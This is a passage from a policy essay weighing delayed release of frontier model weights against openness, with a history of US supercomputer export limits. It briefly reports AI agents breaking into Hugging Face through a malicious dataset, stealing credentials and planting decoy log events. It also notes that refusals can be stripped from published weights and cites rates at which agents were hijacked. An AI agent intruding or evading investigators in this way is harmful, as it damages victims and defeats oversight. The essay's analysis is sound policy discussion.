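Anthropic can see the traffic on its own servers, so its account deserves more weight than an outsider's guess. But it competes with these companies, and no independent party has confirmed its figures. Some critics call the complaint hypocritical, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya points to the AI industry's own use of allegedly pirated books. That criticism of the industry is fair but irrelevant to whether Moonshot copied Claude.

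If the allegations are true, rivals can copy much of a model from its answers alone, even when its weights are private. But a hosted model's safeguards may limit which abilities they can copy. The Decoder suggests that this could explain why K3 did so well on general tests and so badly at hacking, since Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests. If Anthropic published Fable's weights, a rival could remove the refusals and copy its hacking ability too.

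Moonshot may not need Claude's help with hacking for long. It says a version of K3.1 Pro with unrestricted hacking training solved 90.5% of the problems in one hacking test. AISI and CAISI used different tests, so this result doesn't show how much of the gap Moonshot has closed.

### Anthropic's position and the case for publishing sooner

K3's launch also set off the argument in Washington over a ban on Chinese open models. Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign the industry's letter against restrictions, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Some people concluded that it wanted a ban to protect its business.

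Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a statement in late July. He wrote that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights and that open models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, which it could do without publishing anything. His second is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Open weights may make this worse, but he argued that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't stop criminals.

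Amodei asked for three things instead:

- The United States should stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling.
- It should deter industrial-scale distillation, which he thinks can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones but not past them.
- Every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, should have to pass safety tests before release. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

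He disagreed with the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worries that, in biology, a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years to deploy.

The statement leaves open whether Anthropic should ever publish its own models after a delay. Under mandatory testing, a developer could publish a model as soon as it passed, but would have to keep a failed model closed however old it was. A delay would matter only if it gave people time to improve the tests or the defences.

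Anthropic has argued that restricting one source of a capability achieves little. In June, a US export order led it to switch off Fable 5 and another model worldwide. The company objected that the capability that prompted the order was widely available from other models, including GPT-5.5. The Next Web points out that supporters of open weights make much the same argument. Unlike a developer that has published its weights, though, OpenAI can still monitor or withdraw GPT-5.5 because it hosts the model.

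Those who want American developers to publish sooner begin their argument with the benefits of shared technology. Microsoft's industry letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), notes that open-source software supports most of the internet and many US military systems. Google and OpenAI signed the letter while keeping their best models closed, so signing evidently didn't commit companies to opening theirs.

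The Manhattan Institute goes further and wants American laboratories to release capable open models on a predictable schedule. It argues that developers who can't get a capable American open model will build on less secure Chinese ones. In a 2025 government test, agents running on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to be hijacked as those running on two American closed models. OpenAI's gpt-oss resisted hijacking at least as well as every DeepSeek model, so open-weight models aren't necessarily easy to hijack.

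This is a good argument for publishing some American models, but it doesn't show that a company should open its flagship early. A separate model such as gpt-oss could give the hospital a safer choice without releasing the strongest hacking abilities. It would have to be good and cheap enough for people to choose it over K3.1 Pro, which is harder if only the flagship can compete.

### Could developers agree to wait?

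Suppose five developers have equally capable models and all promise to wait a year before publishing the weights, but one publishes after four months. The capability is now public, and the other four achieve little by waiting another eight months. Even if each developer had an independent 90% chance of keeping its promise, the chance that all five would keep it is only 59% (0.9^5). With ten developers, it falls to 35%.

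The temptation to break such an agreement also grows as more developers keep it, because if nobody else is publishing, the first to do so gets every customer who wants a downloadable model. The others would notice at once, since a public release is hard to hide. But they couldn't reverse it, and a sanction could only discourage later breaches.

Chinese companies have strategic reasons to publish weights first. They have less money and hardware than their American rivals, and free weights help them win users abroad. The Beijing Municipal Government celebrated K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. These motives can change, however, because a company that earns more from hosting has more to gain from a delay. Moonshot passed $1 billion in annual recurring revenue in August and may list its shares in Hong Kong in early 2027, according to Mint's *Moonshot AI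 launches Kimi K3.1 Pro with better coding skills* (2026).

An agreement would need to cover only the developers close enough to the frontier to provide a substitute. By Raschka's count, Amazon's Ergo trailed the frontier by nearly four months more than K3.1 Pro did, so if the leading Chinese developers had waited too, the world might have gained three or four months. The gain could be larger if American open models depend on Chinese ones, as the Manhattan Institute says some of the largest do.

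One company's restraint might encourage others, but there is little evidence that American delays have had this effect. The best recent example of restraint is Moonshot's decision to remove hacking data from K3.1 Pro's training because it didn't want to push an open model's hacking ability to the limit. Moonshot reports that this cut the model's score on the hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. It may have acted because of American threats, concern in Beijing or its own judgement of the risk.

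Companies may find it easier to agree on that kind of restraint than on a general delay, because they can still publish immediately and compete on everything else. Amodei similarly thinks limited cooperation with China against AI-made biological weapons may be possible, because a pandemic would threaten China too. Outsiders can also check a company's promise by retraining the published weights to see whether the missing ability comes back.

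## What is lost by waiting?

While a developer waits to publish its weights, people who need their own copy of a model have to use an older or weaker one. Advocates of openness think this is a greater loss than supporters of delay admit. The loss varies a lot by use. A company whose competitors have the newest model may get little from a year-old one, while a scientist repeating an old experiment may want exactly that model.

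### Brooks's case for openness at the frontier

In August 2025 Ben Brooks argued in AI Frontiers that American companies were settling into an "unspoken consensus" to open older or weaker models and keep the best ones closed. OpenAI had just published gpt-oss, and Meta was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models.

If every developer waited a year to publish its weights, each model would eventually become open, but the best open model would always be at least a year old. Brooks expects frontier models to become as necessary as electricity or the web. If they do, he writes, small businesses and public agencies would have to "rent their digital plows from a handful of companies".

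People who rent a model can't probe its weights for hidden faults before they rely on it, adapt it freely to their own work, or be sure that the developer never sees their data. To show the demand for adaptation, Brooks counts the versions people had shared: over 38,000 based on Mistral's models, 140,000 on Meta's Llama and 160,000 on Alibaba's Qwen. These counts are good evidence that people want models they can alter, but most of those models were already behind the closed frontier, so the counts are much weaker evidence that people need the newest ones.

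Brooks also thinks precautionary laws favour closed developers. A company that controls every use of its model can comply with licensing or liability rules more easily than one whose model is on thousands of strangers' computers. He would therefore permit powerful open models by default, and restrict them only when there is convincing evidence of a serious risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce.

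Part of his evidence is now out of date. He wrote that even the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages". Less than a year later, leading American models could exploit about half of the browser flaws in AISI and CAISI's tests. His point about the burden of proof still stands, but there is now much more evidence that models could help bad actors with hacking.

Brooks concedes that open models carry extra risks, and he would accept a law requiring outside tests before release, as long as the developer then made a documented decision. Such tests take time, so his position allows a wait of weeks or perhaps months. He rejects uncertainty about a model's risks as a reason to keep it closed, and a long minimum delay keeps models closed for that reason.

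### The industry letter

Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, interprets Microsoft's letter of 24 July 2026 as an attempt to prevent American limits on open models. Many of the letter's 25 original signatories had money at stake. Nvidia and Dell, for example, sell the hardware people need to run such models themselves.

The signatories argue that open weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and create competition in models, chips and cloud services. They also want customers to be able to leave a supplier without losing what they have built.

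Late publication would partly address that last concern. When a US export order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5 in June, a customer with an older Claude on its own servers could have kept working. An old model can also limit what a developer charges for its new one, but only for customers who could manage with the old one.

The letter acknowledges that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control and altered copies are hard to trace. But it argues that defenders need comparable models because attackers already use advanced AI. This is a good reason to publish a capability only if attackers have already obtained it elsewhere.

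The signatories advise organisations to save frontier-scale models for "genuine frontier problems" and use smaller, specialised ones for everything else, but they don't say how soon a company should open a model. If their advice is good, most organisations would lose little from a delay that applies only to frontier models.

### Hugging Face's investigation

The best-known example of a defender who needed open weights is Hugging Face. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI agents got into the company's systems in July through a malicious dataset, stole credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion. Staff then had to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 events, some of them decoys.

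They first sent the material to leading closed models through commercial APIs. An investigator has to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the models' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did* reports that Claude Fable 5 was among the models they tried, and quotes Hugging Face's Yacine Jernite as saying that using hosted models was also slower and more expensive.

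Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, which Z.AI had released about a month earlier, and ran it on its own servers. Hugging Face says AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days. The stolen credentials in the log also never left the company.

According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, concluded that all defenders need more powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, points out that his business is built around open models. The company was more careful in its own disclosure, which advises defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, and adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

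The incident shows that safeguards can obstruct a real investigation and that a self-hosted model can avoid this. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the attack, confirms that Hugging Face was already investigating with open models when the two companies' teams made contact. But as Commey notes, nobody ran a matched comparison, so it is unclear how much GLM-5.2 itself contributed. One case also can't show how often hosted models refuse such work.

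Hugging Face's experience also doesn't show that a release delay would have hurt. The closed models failed because of their safeguards, not because they lacked ability. Claude Opus 4.6, which roughly matched GLM-5.2 in AISI's short hacking tests, was five months old by July. If Anthropic had published its weights after four months, Hugging Face might have finished the job with that model instead. If Z.AI had held GLM-5.2 back until the autumn, Hugging Face could have tried GLM-5, which was released in February. Either model might have failed, since AISI tested the models on attacking systems rather than on reading logs. Someone could find out by giving the same log to several older models.

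AI companies can also help defenders without publishing anything. Commey suggests that critical organisations keep a vetted model on their own servers under a private arrangement, or that hosts create an emergency mode for identified investigators. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme after the attack, but Hugging Face is well known in the industry. A small hospital that discovers an intrusion on a Saturday night may not get approval before Monday. It could use a downloaded model immediately if it had the hardware and someone who knew how.

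### How fast a model loses its value

A simple calculation shows why the same delay can be expensive for one user and cheap for another. Suppose a model's usefulness to somebody halves every h months after launch. If they can start using it only after a delay of d months, the share of its total value that remains is

2^(−d/h).

For a software company that competes with firms using the newest models, h might be 6 months. A twelve-month delay then leaves 2^(−12/6), or 25%, of the model's value. For a hospital that uses the model to summarise letters, h might be 24 months, because the letters don't get harder. The same delay then leaves 2^(−12/24), or 71%. These half-lives are invented, and the calculation compares having the model with having nothing, so the real loss is smaller if the user has a decent substitute in the meantime.

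Grok 2.5 offers a rare chance to see what people do with an old flagship model. In early September 2026, a year after xAI published the weights under the name Grok 2, Hugging Face listed 9,066 downloads in the previous month and seven fine-tuned versions. None of the hosting companies that work with Hugging Face offered the model. By late July, Dell's catalogue of models for companies' own servers had already marked it as deprecated, meaning that Dell might remove it.

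Age is only one possible reason Grok 2 did poorly. The model takes up about 500 gigabytes and needs eight large graphics chips, and several better open models were already available when it came out. Its licence also bars people from using it to train other large models, according to The Decoder's *xAI has released Grok 2 as an open model*. A smaller model of the same age with a permissive licence might have done much better.

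Timing probably matters, though. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) describes how an open model typically attracts a burst of interest soon after publication, followed by a long decline. A delayed model has to attract that first burst when people already have newer models to try.

### How old are the models that scientists study?

Researchers often publish results about old models. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif, 2026) compared the date of each medical paper with the release date of the newest model it named. The average gap grew from about four months in early 2023 to eighteen months in mid-2026. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) made a similar comparison for a hand-picked set of 40 publications, mostly journal articles and preprints (papers that haven't yet been peer reviewed).

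| Type of paper | Median age of newest model named | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Medical preprints | 3 months | Bin Tareaf and colleagues |
| Medical randomised trials | 21 months | Bin Tareaf and colleagues |
| Generative-AI preprints | 56 days | *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* |
| Generative-AI journal articles | 395 days | *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* |

A twelve-month delay seems likely to hold back most of the preprints a lot. It could also affect the trials, even though their models were at least a year old at publication, because the work began earlier. A trial published 21 months after a model's launch may have started when the model was two months old, when its weights would still have been private.

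Slow research is only part of the explanation. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that 62% of the randomised trials had tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on families still in development, the trials used models about as recent as those in other papers, though this group included only 22 trials. Many researchers were evidently content with an old model even when they could have used a newer one.

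Scientists are using models for shorter periods. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) tracked 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them, counting only papers that used a model as part of their method. Use of models released in 2019 peaked after 4 years, while use of models released in 2023 peaked after 18 months. A one-year delay would have taken up a quarter of the time to peak use for the 2019 models and two thirds of it for the 2023 models.

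Trišović estimates that the time to peak falls by 27% with each release year. If that continued, models released in 2026 would peak after about seven months (18 × 0.73³), and a one-year delay would end after the peak. The seven-month figure is rough because the data are annual counts, but it suggests that a fixed delay harms science more as models are replaced faster.

### Research that needs the old model

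Old models keep their value most clearly for reproducing published work. A scientist who wants to check a 2025 result needs the model that produced it, and a better one won't do. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,242 biomedical papers. In about 42% of the cases where a paper used a particular model, the developer had withdrawn that model by the time of publication or was due to do so within two years.

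A delay does almost no harm to scientists who want to rerun earlier studies, provided that the weights come out before hosted access ends. Anthropic, for instance, withdrew Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2025, 16 months after launching it, and a third of the 172 papers that used the model came out after the withdrawal. If Anthropic had published the weights a year after launch, other scientists could still rerun the work in all 172 papers.

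Repeating an experiment also requires the same weights that the original experiment used. Meta and Mistral both trained their models further before releasing the weights, so an experiment first run on the hosted version of Muse Spark or Mistral Large 4 might give a different result on the open version. Wolfrath and colleagues add that researchers also need the original prompts and settings.

Safety research falls somewhere in between. Che and colleagues did their tampering experiments on a small Llama 3 model that was well behind the frontier by then. Researchers can often use old weights to develop methods for studying a model's internal workings, too. But someone who wants to warn the public about a fault in a popular model needs access while people are using it. The weights of the GPT-4o update that encouraged self-harm would still be worth studying a year later, but that would be too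 late to help the people who had talked to it.

### What can fill the gap?

Supporters of delay can reply that hosted access already meets many of these needs. Wolfrath and colleagues found that 78% of the model uses in the biomedical papers were of closed commercial models. Most of these researchers didn't need to wait for weights, although they had to trust the company not to change the model mid-study without notice.

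Smaller open models cover some of the rest. Commey notes that the larger gpt-oss model runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics chip and the smaller one needs only 16 gigabytes of memory, far less than Kimi K3 requires. A clinic with one server would gain little from the weights of a large flagship model, whenever they were released. Brooks could answer that a small model is still second-rate, which is true for the hardest work.

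A promised release date also reduces what is lost by waiting, because a hospital that knows the date can avoid signing a three-year contract for something else. Hugging Face advises testing a model before an emergency, so a careful defender will usually be running one that is weeks or months old anyway.

But people who plan around a date are worse off if the developer misses it. Wolfrath and colleagues list 69 biomedical papers that used Grok 3. xAI withdrew the model on 15 May 2026, when the promised weights were already overdue. Anyone who wanted to check those papers in June or July could not use xAI's hosted model or download the weights.

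## What happened when computer export limits were raised to match foreign supply?

For decades the US government limited exports of fast computers, and raised the limits as similar machines became easier to get elsewhere. A developer follows much the same logic when it publishes a model's weights once open rivals have matched it. Between 1991 and 2002 the export limit rose almost a thousandfold. Officials often had good evidence that the old limit was failing, but they seldom worked out how the newly exportable machines would affect other countries' weapons programmes.

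### How the controls worked

The Export Administration Act of 1979 let the president require licences for exports that could threaten national security. The government set a performance limit for computers, and companies needed a Commerce Department licence to sell faster ones to certain countries. From the early 1990s, officials measured performance in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The score came from a formula, so two computers with the same score could perform very differently on a real task.

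In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four "tiers" by how much they worried it. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report from Congress's audit agency, describes the rules:

- Western Europe, Japan and a few others needed no licence.
- Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Central and Eastern Europe needed one above 10,000 MTOPS.
- China, Russia, India, Pakistan and about 46 others needed one above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers, and from 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers or suspected weapons developers.
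- Iran, Iraq, North Korea and a few others could buy essentially nothing.

The 1979 act also described "foreign availability". A product meets this test if buyers in the controlled countries can get it from outside the United States without restriction, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality, so that the American control no longer achieves its purpose. A Japanese supercomputer wouldn't count if Japan also refused to sell it to China, and a single prototype in a Moscow laboratory wouldn't count because the quantity is too small.

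Until November 1997, the president could raise the limits without studying foreign availability. A law enacted that month required a report to Congress each time the limit rose for countries of concern. The report had to cover the foreign availability of computers between the old and new limits, all their military uses, and how those uses would affect American security.

### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

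The table gives the main limits, which from 1996 on are those for the tier that included China and Russia. The first two come from a Stanford University study, the third and the last from GAO, and the others from *White House Announcement of February 3, 2006* (2006) by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls.

| Date | Limit in MTOPS | Notes |
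|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Definition of a "supercomputer" agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | Same definition, raised |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 for military buyers |
| Before August 2000 | 20,000 | Lower for military buyers |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Same limit for all buyers from here on |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | |

The limit rose faster towards the end. Between August 2000 and January 2002 it grew almost sevenfold, doubling about every six months.

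By then few people thought MTOPS was a good measure. The formula counted the short calculations that ordinary chips use for sound and video, which overstated their scientific ability by up to a factor of two. It also gave collections of cheap chips scores similar to those of vector computers, specialised machines that mattered more to weapons designers.

In April 2006 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* replaced MTOPS with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT). A teraflop is a trillion calculations per second. The formula counts only high-precision arithmetic, then multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The bureau set the limit at 0.75 WT, so a computer with non-vector processors could perform 0.75/0.3 = 2.5 trillion calculations per second before its maker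 needed a licence, compared with 0.75/0.9, or about 0.83 trillion, for a vector computer.

### Why the limits kept rising

Within a few years, many ordinary computers were fast enough to exceed the old limits. In January 1985 the Commerce Department had freed early personal computers such as the IBM PC-XT from export limits, because makers around the world were selling millions of small machines that nobody could track. The same problem later arose with faster machines. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, note that most new desktop computers in 2004 scored between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS. If the 1996 limit had still applied, an exporter would have needed a licence to sell many ordinary office computers to a Chinese company.

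Buyers could also link many slower computers into a cluster to work on one problem. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000) reports that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts, while the government still controlled single machines above 28,000 MTOPS. One of these clusters was at a research centre in India. GAO concluded that the control system was ineffective because it couldn't stop a country from buying uncontrolled machines and connecting them.

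Foreign supply gave little support for raising the limit to 7,000 MTOPS in 1996, despite what officials said about availability. In 1998 GAO looked for companies that could supply China, Russia or India with computers above 2,000 MTOPS. Three Japanese companies competed worldwide, but two said they had sold nothing to that group of countries, and the third gave no usable figures. A German company had made several such sales. Japan and Germany both had export controls of their own. China's domestic machines reached about 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000, and Russia had apparently never built one faster than 2,000. GAO found that computers above 2,000 MTOPS weren't readily available to these countries under the legal test.

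Much of the foreign supply came from the United States. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated sales abroad, and the Indian machines and some of the Russian ones used American processors. By 2006 there was real foreign supply, and the bureau set the 0.75 WT limit partly because Chinese clusters built from ordinary parts had made the list of the world's 500 fastest computers.

Computer companies pressed for most of the changes. In the early 1990s, makers of workstations (powerful desktop machines for engineers) found that their products now counted as supercomputers. When Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics in February 1993, an employee challenged him to lift the limits. That September, his administration proposed raising the threshold from 195 to 2,000 MTOPS, but talks with Japan produced an increase to only 1,500. The rise to 190,000 followed a letter from a coalition of computer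 companies in August 2001.

### The Stanford search for a workable limit

The Commerce and Defense Departments commissioned a study of where to set the limit. In that study, *Building on the Basics*, Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart (1995) argued that controls make sense only if some important military problems need fast computers, countries of concern have the skill to work on those problems, and the machines can be controlled in practice.

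The study turned these conditions into a range within which a useful limit has to lie. The lower bound is the performance that nobody can keep from spreading, which depends on how small the machines are, how many have been sold, who resells them and how easily owners can upgrade them. The study allowed up to two years after launch for a product to reach that point. By then, according to GAO's summary of the argument, buyers are replacing the machine and its maker no longer knows where the old ones go. The upper bound is the lowest performance required by any important military use that still needs a controllable machine.

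In mid-1995 Goodman and colleagues put the bottom of the range for an export limit at 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS. They found that one group of weapons research tasks started at about 7,000 MTOPS, and a group of battlefield tasks, such as detailed weather forecasting and defence against anti-ship missiles, started at about 10,000. A limit of, say, 6,000 would still have been above the bottom of the range and below both groups of tasks.

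Goodman and colleagues expected that room to disappear quickly. They forecast that the uncontrollable level would reach about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997, enough for the easiest research tasks, and pass 16,000 before 2000, enough for the easiest battlefield tasks too. A limit could still have restricted the machines needed for harder tasks, but they suspected that most military uses would run on uncontrollable machines by the end of the decade. They recommended reviewing the limit at least once a year. They also wanted American users to get new technology well before foreign users, which resembles giving defenders a new AI model first.

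Goodman, Wolcott and Homer repeated the exercise in *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998) and concluded that controls were still viable but much weaker. It was getting hard to find a military use that was extremely important, that a country of concern would probably pursue, and that would be severely held back without a computer whose export could be controlled.

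When the second study came out, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration said the first, from 1995, had correctly predicted that computers above 2,000 MTOPS would be widely available by 1997. That was a weak test, because the 1995 study had already called machines twice as fast uncontrollable and expected the same of 7,500-MTOPS machines by 1997.

### GAO's criticism and the government's reply

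GAO's 1998 report accepted that technology was making control harder, but found no data or analysis behind the study's claim that computers below 7,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. The study never estimated what it would cost to control them. It was also vague about how many machines would be too many to track, giving a range from 200 to several thousand. The government had asked for an assessment of what countries of concern could do with fast computers, but the study covered only American uses. Its lead researcher told GAO that the government didn't have good enough data on those countries' uses.

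The Commerce Department replied that foreign availability was an outdated Cold War concept. It argued that in a global market, officials should look at worldwide availability, including American products that leak through resellers. It added that computing power was a secondary need for many weapons programmes. When GAO asked for the research behind this, the department cited only the Stanford study. GAO also pointed out that six months earlier, the department's annual report had called setting limits above foreign availability the key to effective controls.

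The department had the better argument about leaks, because a weapons laboratory can use an American computer bought through a reseller as easily as a Japanese one. But "available worldwide" is a looser test than the one in the act, so officials can more easily claim, without checking, that a product meets it.

The report that justified raising the limit to 190,000 predicted that servers with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips would be widely available in early 2002, and listed ten companies as makers. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) reports that when its staff contacted all ten that May, only Unisys was producing such a server. Others planned to start in 2003 or later, or had no plans, because they saw little software or demand for such powerful machines. A market research firm had recorded no shipments in the first quarter.

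The prediction had come from the industry, which feared losing the Chinese market to foreign competitors. Commerce officials said they hadn't done a formal study of foreign availability because the industry had made its case informally. Senior officials also said the department lacked the resources for such studies.

The security analysis was even less thorough. The new limit loosened controls on machines of up to 190,000 MTOPS, which could meet 98% of the Defense Department's own computing needs. Defense officials told GAO that they had based the figure on the market and on what they thought they could control, not on the machines' military uses. The president's report said the computers would be of little value to countries that didn't know how to use them, but it didn't discuss China and Russia, which knew how.

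The State Department agreed that the report had gaps, but thought its main conclusion was right. It said that clusters of linked computers could do the vast majority of the work, though perhaps slightly more slowly, and that America's own nuclear laboratories were moving to them. A Defense Department analysis from October 2001 had found that clusters don't match a stand-alone machine. GAO accepted that countries could build clusters, but noted that they take a lot of labour to run and are somewhat slower. The higher limit let those countries avoid these drawbacks by buying a stand-alone machine instead.

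The increase also weakened the government's argument about foreign competition. In 2002 the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a forum in which 33 countries coordinate such controls, still had a limit of 28,000. GAO concluded that American exporters now had the advantage over foreign competitors. The Commerce Department responded that most members wanted to stop controlling computers. That December the forum also agreed to a limit of 190,000.

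GAO criticised five of these presidential justifications between 2000 and 2006, but the limits stayed in place. Its *Export Controls* (2001) found that the rise to 85,000 wasn't adequately justified, and its *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) reached a similar conclusion about the new APP limit.

### What followed the 1996 rise

The clearest result was that the Commerce Department approved far fewer licences for fast computers, 42 in fiscal year 1997 compared with 395 in fiscal year 1995. Exporters, instead of the government, had to judge whether a Chinese buyer was civilian or military, often without enough information. From January 1996 to September 1997, they sold 77 fast computers to China and 19 to India without individual licences.

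Companies illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. Congress worried that such computers could help weapons programmes, and in 1997 it passed a law that gave the government ten days to object to a proposed sale. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 export violations and was fined $8.5 million.

It is unclear how much the higher limits helped foreign weapons programmes. The Energy Department finished a study in June 1998, more than two years after the limits were raised. It concluded that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme most, particularly if a treaty banned test explosions. A country new to nuclear weapons, it found, could design a simple one on a personal computer. The study only estimated what the computers could do, and nobody seems to have measured their actual effect. Inspectors could confirm that a computer was in the right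 building but normally couldn't tell what it was calculating.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025 the Biden administration applied the same idea to model weights. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, a Commerce Department rule mainly about AI chips, also required a licence to send some closed weights to most countries. The requirement initially covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted published weights, and it tied the limit to the best open model so that companies wouldn't need a licence for a closed model weaker than one anybody could download.

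The table shows how such a limit would move if officials ranked models by the number of calculations used to train them. The models are invented, and the figures are in units of 10²⁶ calculations.

| Largest open model | Limit | Closed model A (1.5) | Closed model B (5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | Needs a licence | Needs a licence |
| 2 | 2 | Free to export | Needs a licence |
| 6 | 6 | Free to export | Free to export |

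The developers of A and B do nothing in this example. Other companies' releases raise the limit, which allows first one model and then the other to be published. The limit therefore keeps rising, as the accepted level of risk does when releases are judged by marginal risk.

In practice a limit based on training calculations might hardly have moved. Training takes roughly six calculations per active weight for each token of data. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model in late 2026, uses about 104 billion weights at a time, so it would have needed

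10²⁶ / (6 × 1.04 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or 160 trillion, to reach the starting limit. With 40 trillion, which was a very large training set by the standards of 2025, the total would be only a quarter of that limit. (Later stages of training would add something.) A limit of this kind could have stayed at 10²⁶ even though K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1 on a general index.

If officials had compared models by general test scores, Anthropic could have exported the weights of Fable 5.1 without a licence once K3.1 Pro was released. If they had compared hacking ability, the licence requirement might have lasted longer. MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second) had a similar fault, since two computers could have the same rating when one was much more useful for weapons work.

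A company would have needed a licence to send a powerful closed model to a single foreign customer, but not to publish the model's weights worldwide, because published weights were exempt.

The limit never changed, because the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced on 13 May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The department argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries.

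### From computers to weights

The act's test of foreign availability works for weights, but the result depends almost entirely on whether the foreign model is of comparable quality. Once Moonshot AI published K3.1 Pro, people in nearly any country could get it from a foreign source, and the requirement of sufficient quantity was met because one file can supply everyone. A developer that wants to treat K3.1 Pro as a substitute for its own model therefore has to show that the two are comparable in the abilities that worry people, as well as on a general index. The developer can test K3.1 Pro directly, so it has no excuse for relying on a forecast as the Commerce Department did in 2002.

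Goodman and colleagues' range also applies to AI models. Suppose attackers need a model that solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks before they can do serious damage. The best open model solves 40%, and a developer is withholding one that solves 70%. Withholding it protects people, as the computer limit did in 1995. Once an open model reaches 65%, most of that protection is gone. Somebody has to find out where the threshold is, and GAO complained for eight years that nobody in government had done the equivalent work for computers.

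The comparison fails in that governments keep more control over exported computers than over published weights. Officials could count the 77 computers that went to China and ask to inspect them, though China allowed few visits and more than 700 checks were outstanding by 2002. They could also refuse the next licence or set different limits for each group of countries, whereas a developer can't publish weights for Western Europe and Japan alone. Computers age, need spare parts and work best with their maker's software, while people can copy weights at almost no cost and the copies don't wear out. However, very large models need powerful servers, so hardware controls can still slow some users after publication.

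Mistakes are also easier to correct with hardware than with model weights. If the government had accepted GAO's findings in the summer of 2002, it could have lowered the limit again before companies shipped many of the new servers. A developer that publishes weights because it wrongly expects rivals to catch up next month can't take them back, so it needs better evidence than an export official does. GAO found that officials often didn't have enough evidence even for decisions about computers.

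## Should retired frontier models be published or only preserved?

When a developer retires a hosted model, customers lose access to it, but the developer can keep the weights. Storing them privately costs little and allows the developer to publish them later. Private storage is enough for the historical record, provided the company lasts. But scientists need some way to run the model if they want to repeat an experiment, and users need the weights themselves if they want to keep using the model regardless of what the developer decides.

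### What retirement involves

After Anthropic retires a model, requests to it fail. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company first labels the model "deprecated", which means it still works but customers should move to a named replacement. Anthropic switches the model off at least 60 days after announcing the retirement. Some cloud companies that sell Claude set their own dates, so a model can disappear from one service and still work on another.

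OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but kept it available through the API. Google planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model from 1 December 2026, according to TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026). Customers' software keeps working after such a switch, but a scientist who missed the notice could spend weeks studying the wrong model.

Hosted models often last little more than a year. Claude 3 Opus was available for 22 months, Opus 4 for about 13 and Opus 4.1 for 12. AI Central's *Nothing Lasts Forever* cites an estimate that models used to last 18 to 24 months and now last 6 to 12. A developer with a twelve-month release delay would therefore publish a model's weights at about the time it retired the model.

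### The options

A developer has five main choices for the weights of a retired model.

| What the developer does | Who can run the model | Can it change its mind later? |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes the weights | Nobody | No |
| Keeps them privately | Its own staff | Yes |
| Gives researchers access | People it approves | Yes |
| Deposits a copy with a third party | Nobody, until agreed conditions hold | Only if the agreement allows it |
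| Publishes them | Anyone with the hardware | No |

Storing a retired model is cheap, since even one the size of Kimi K3 fits on a single ordinary hard drive. Keeping it available to users is expensive because each model needs its own chips reserved, even if hardly anyone uses it. Anthropic says this cost rises roughly in proportion to the number of models it serves.

Research access can mean hosted access by application, or the kind of sandbox that *Beyond the Binary* proposes for risky models.

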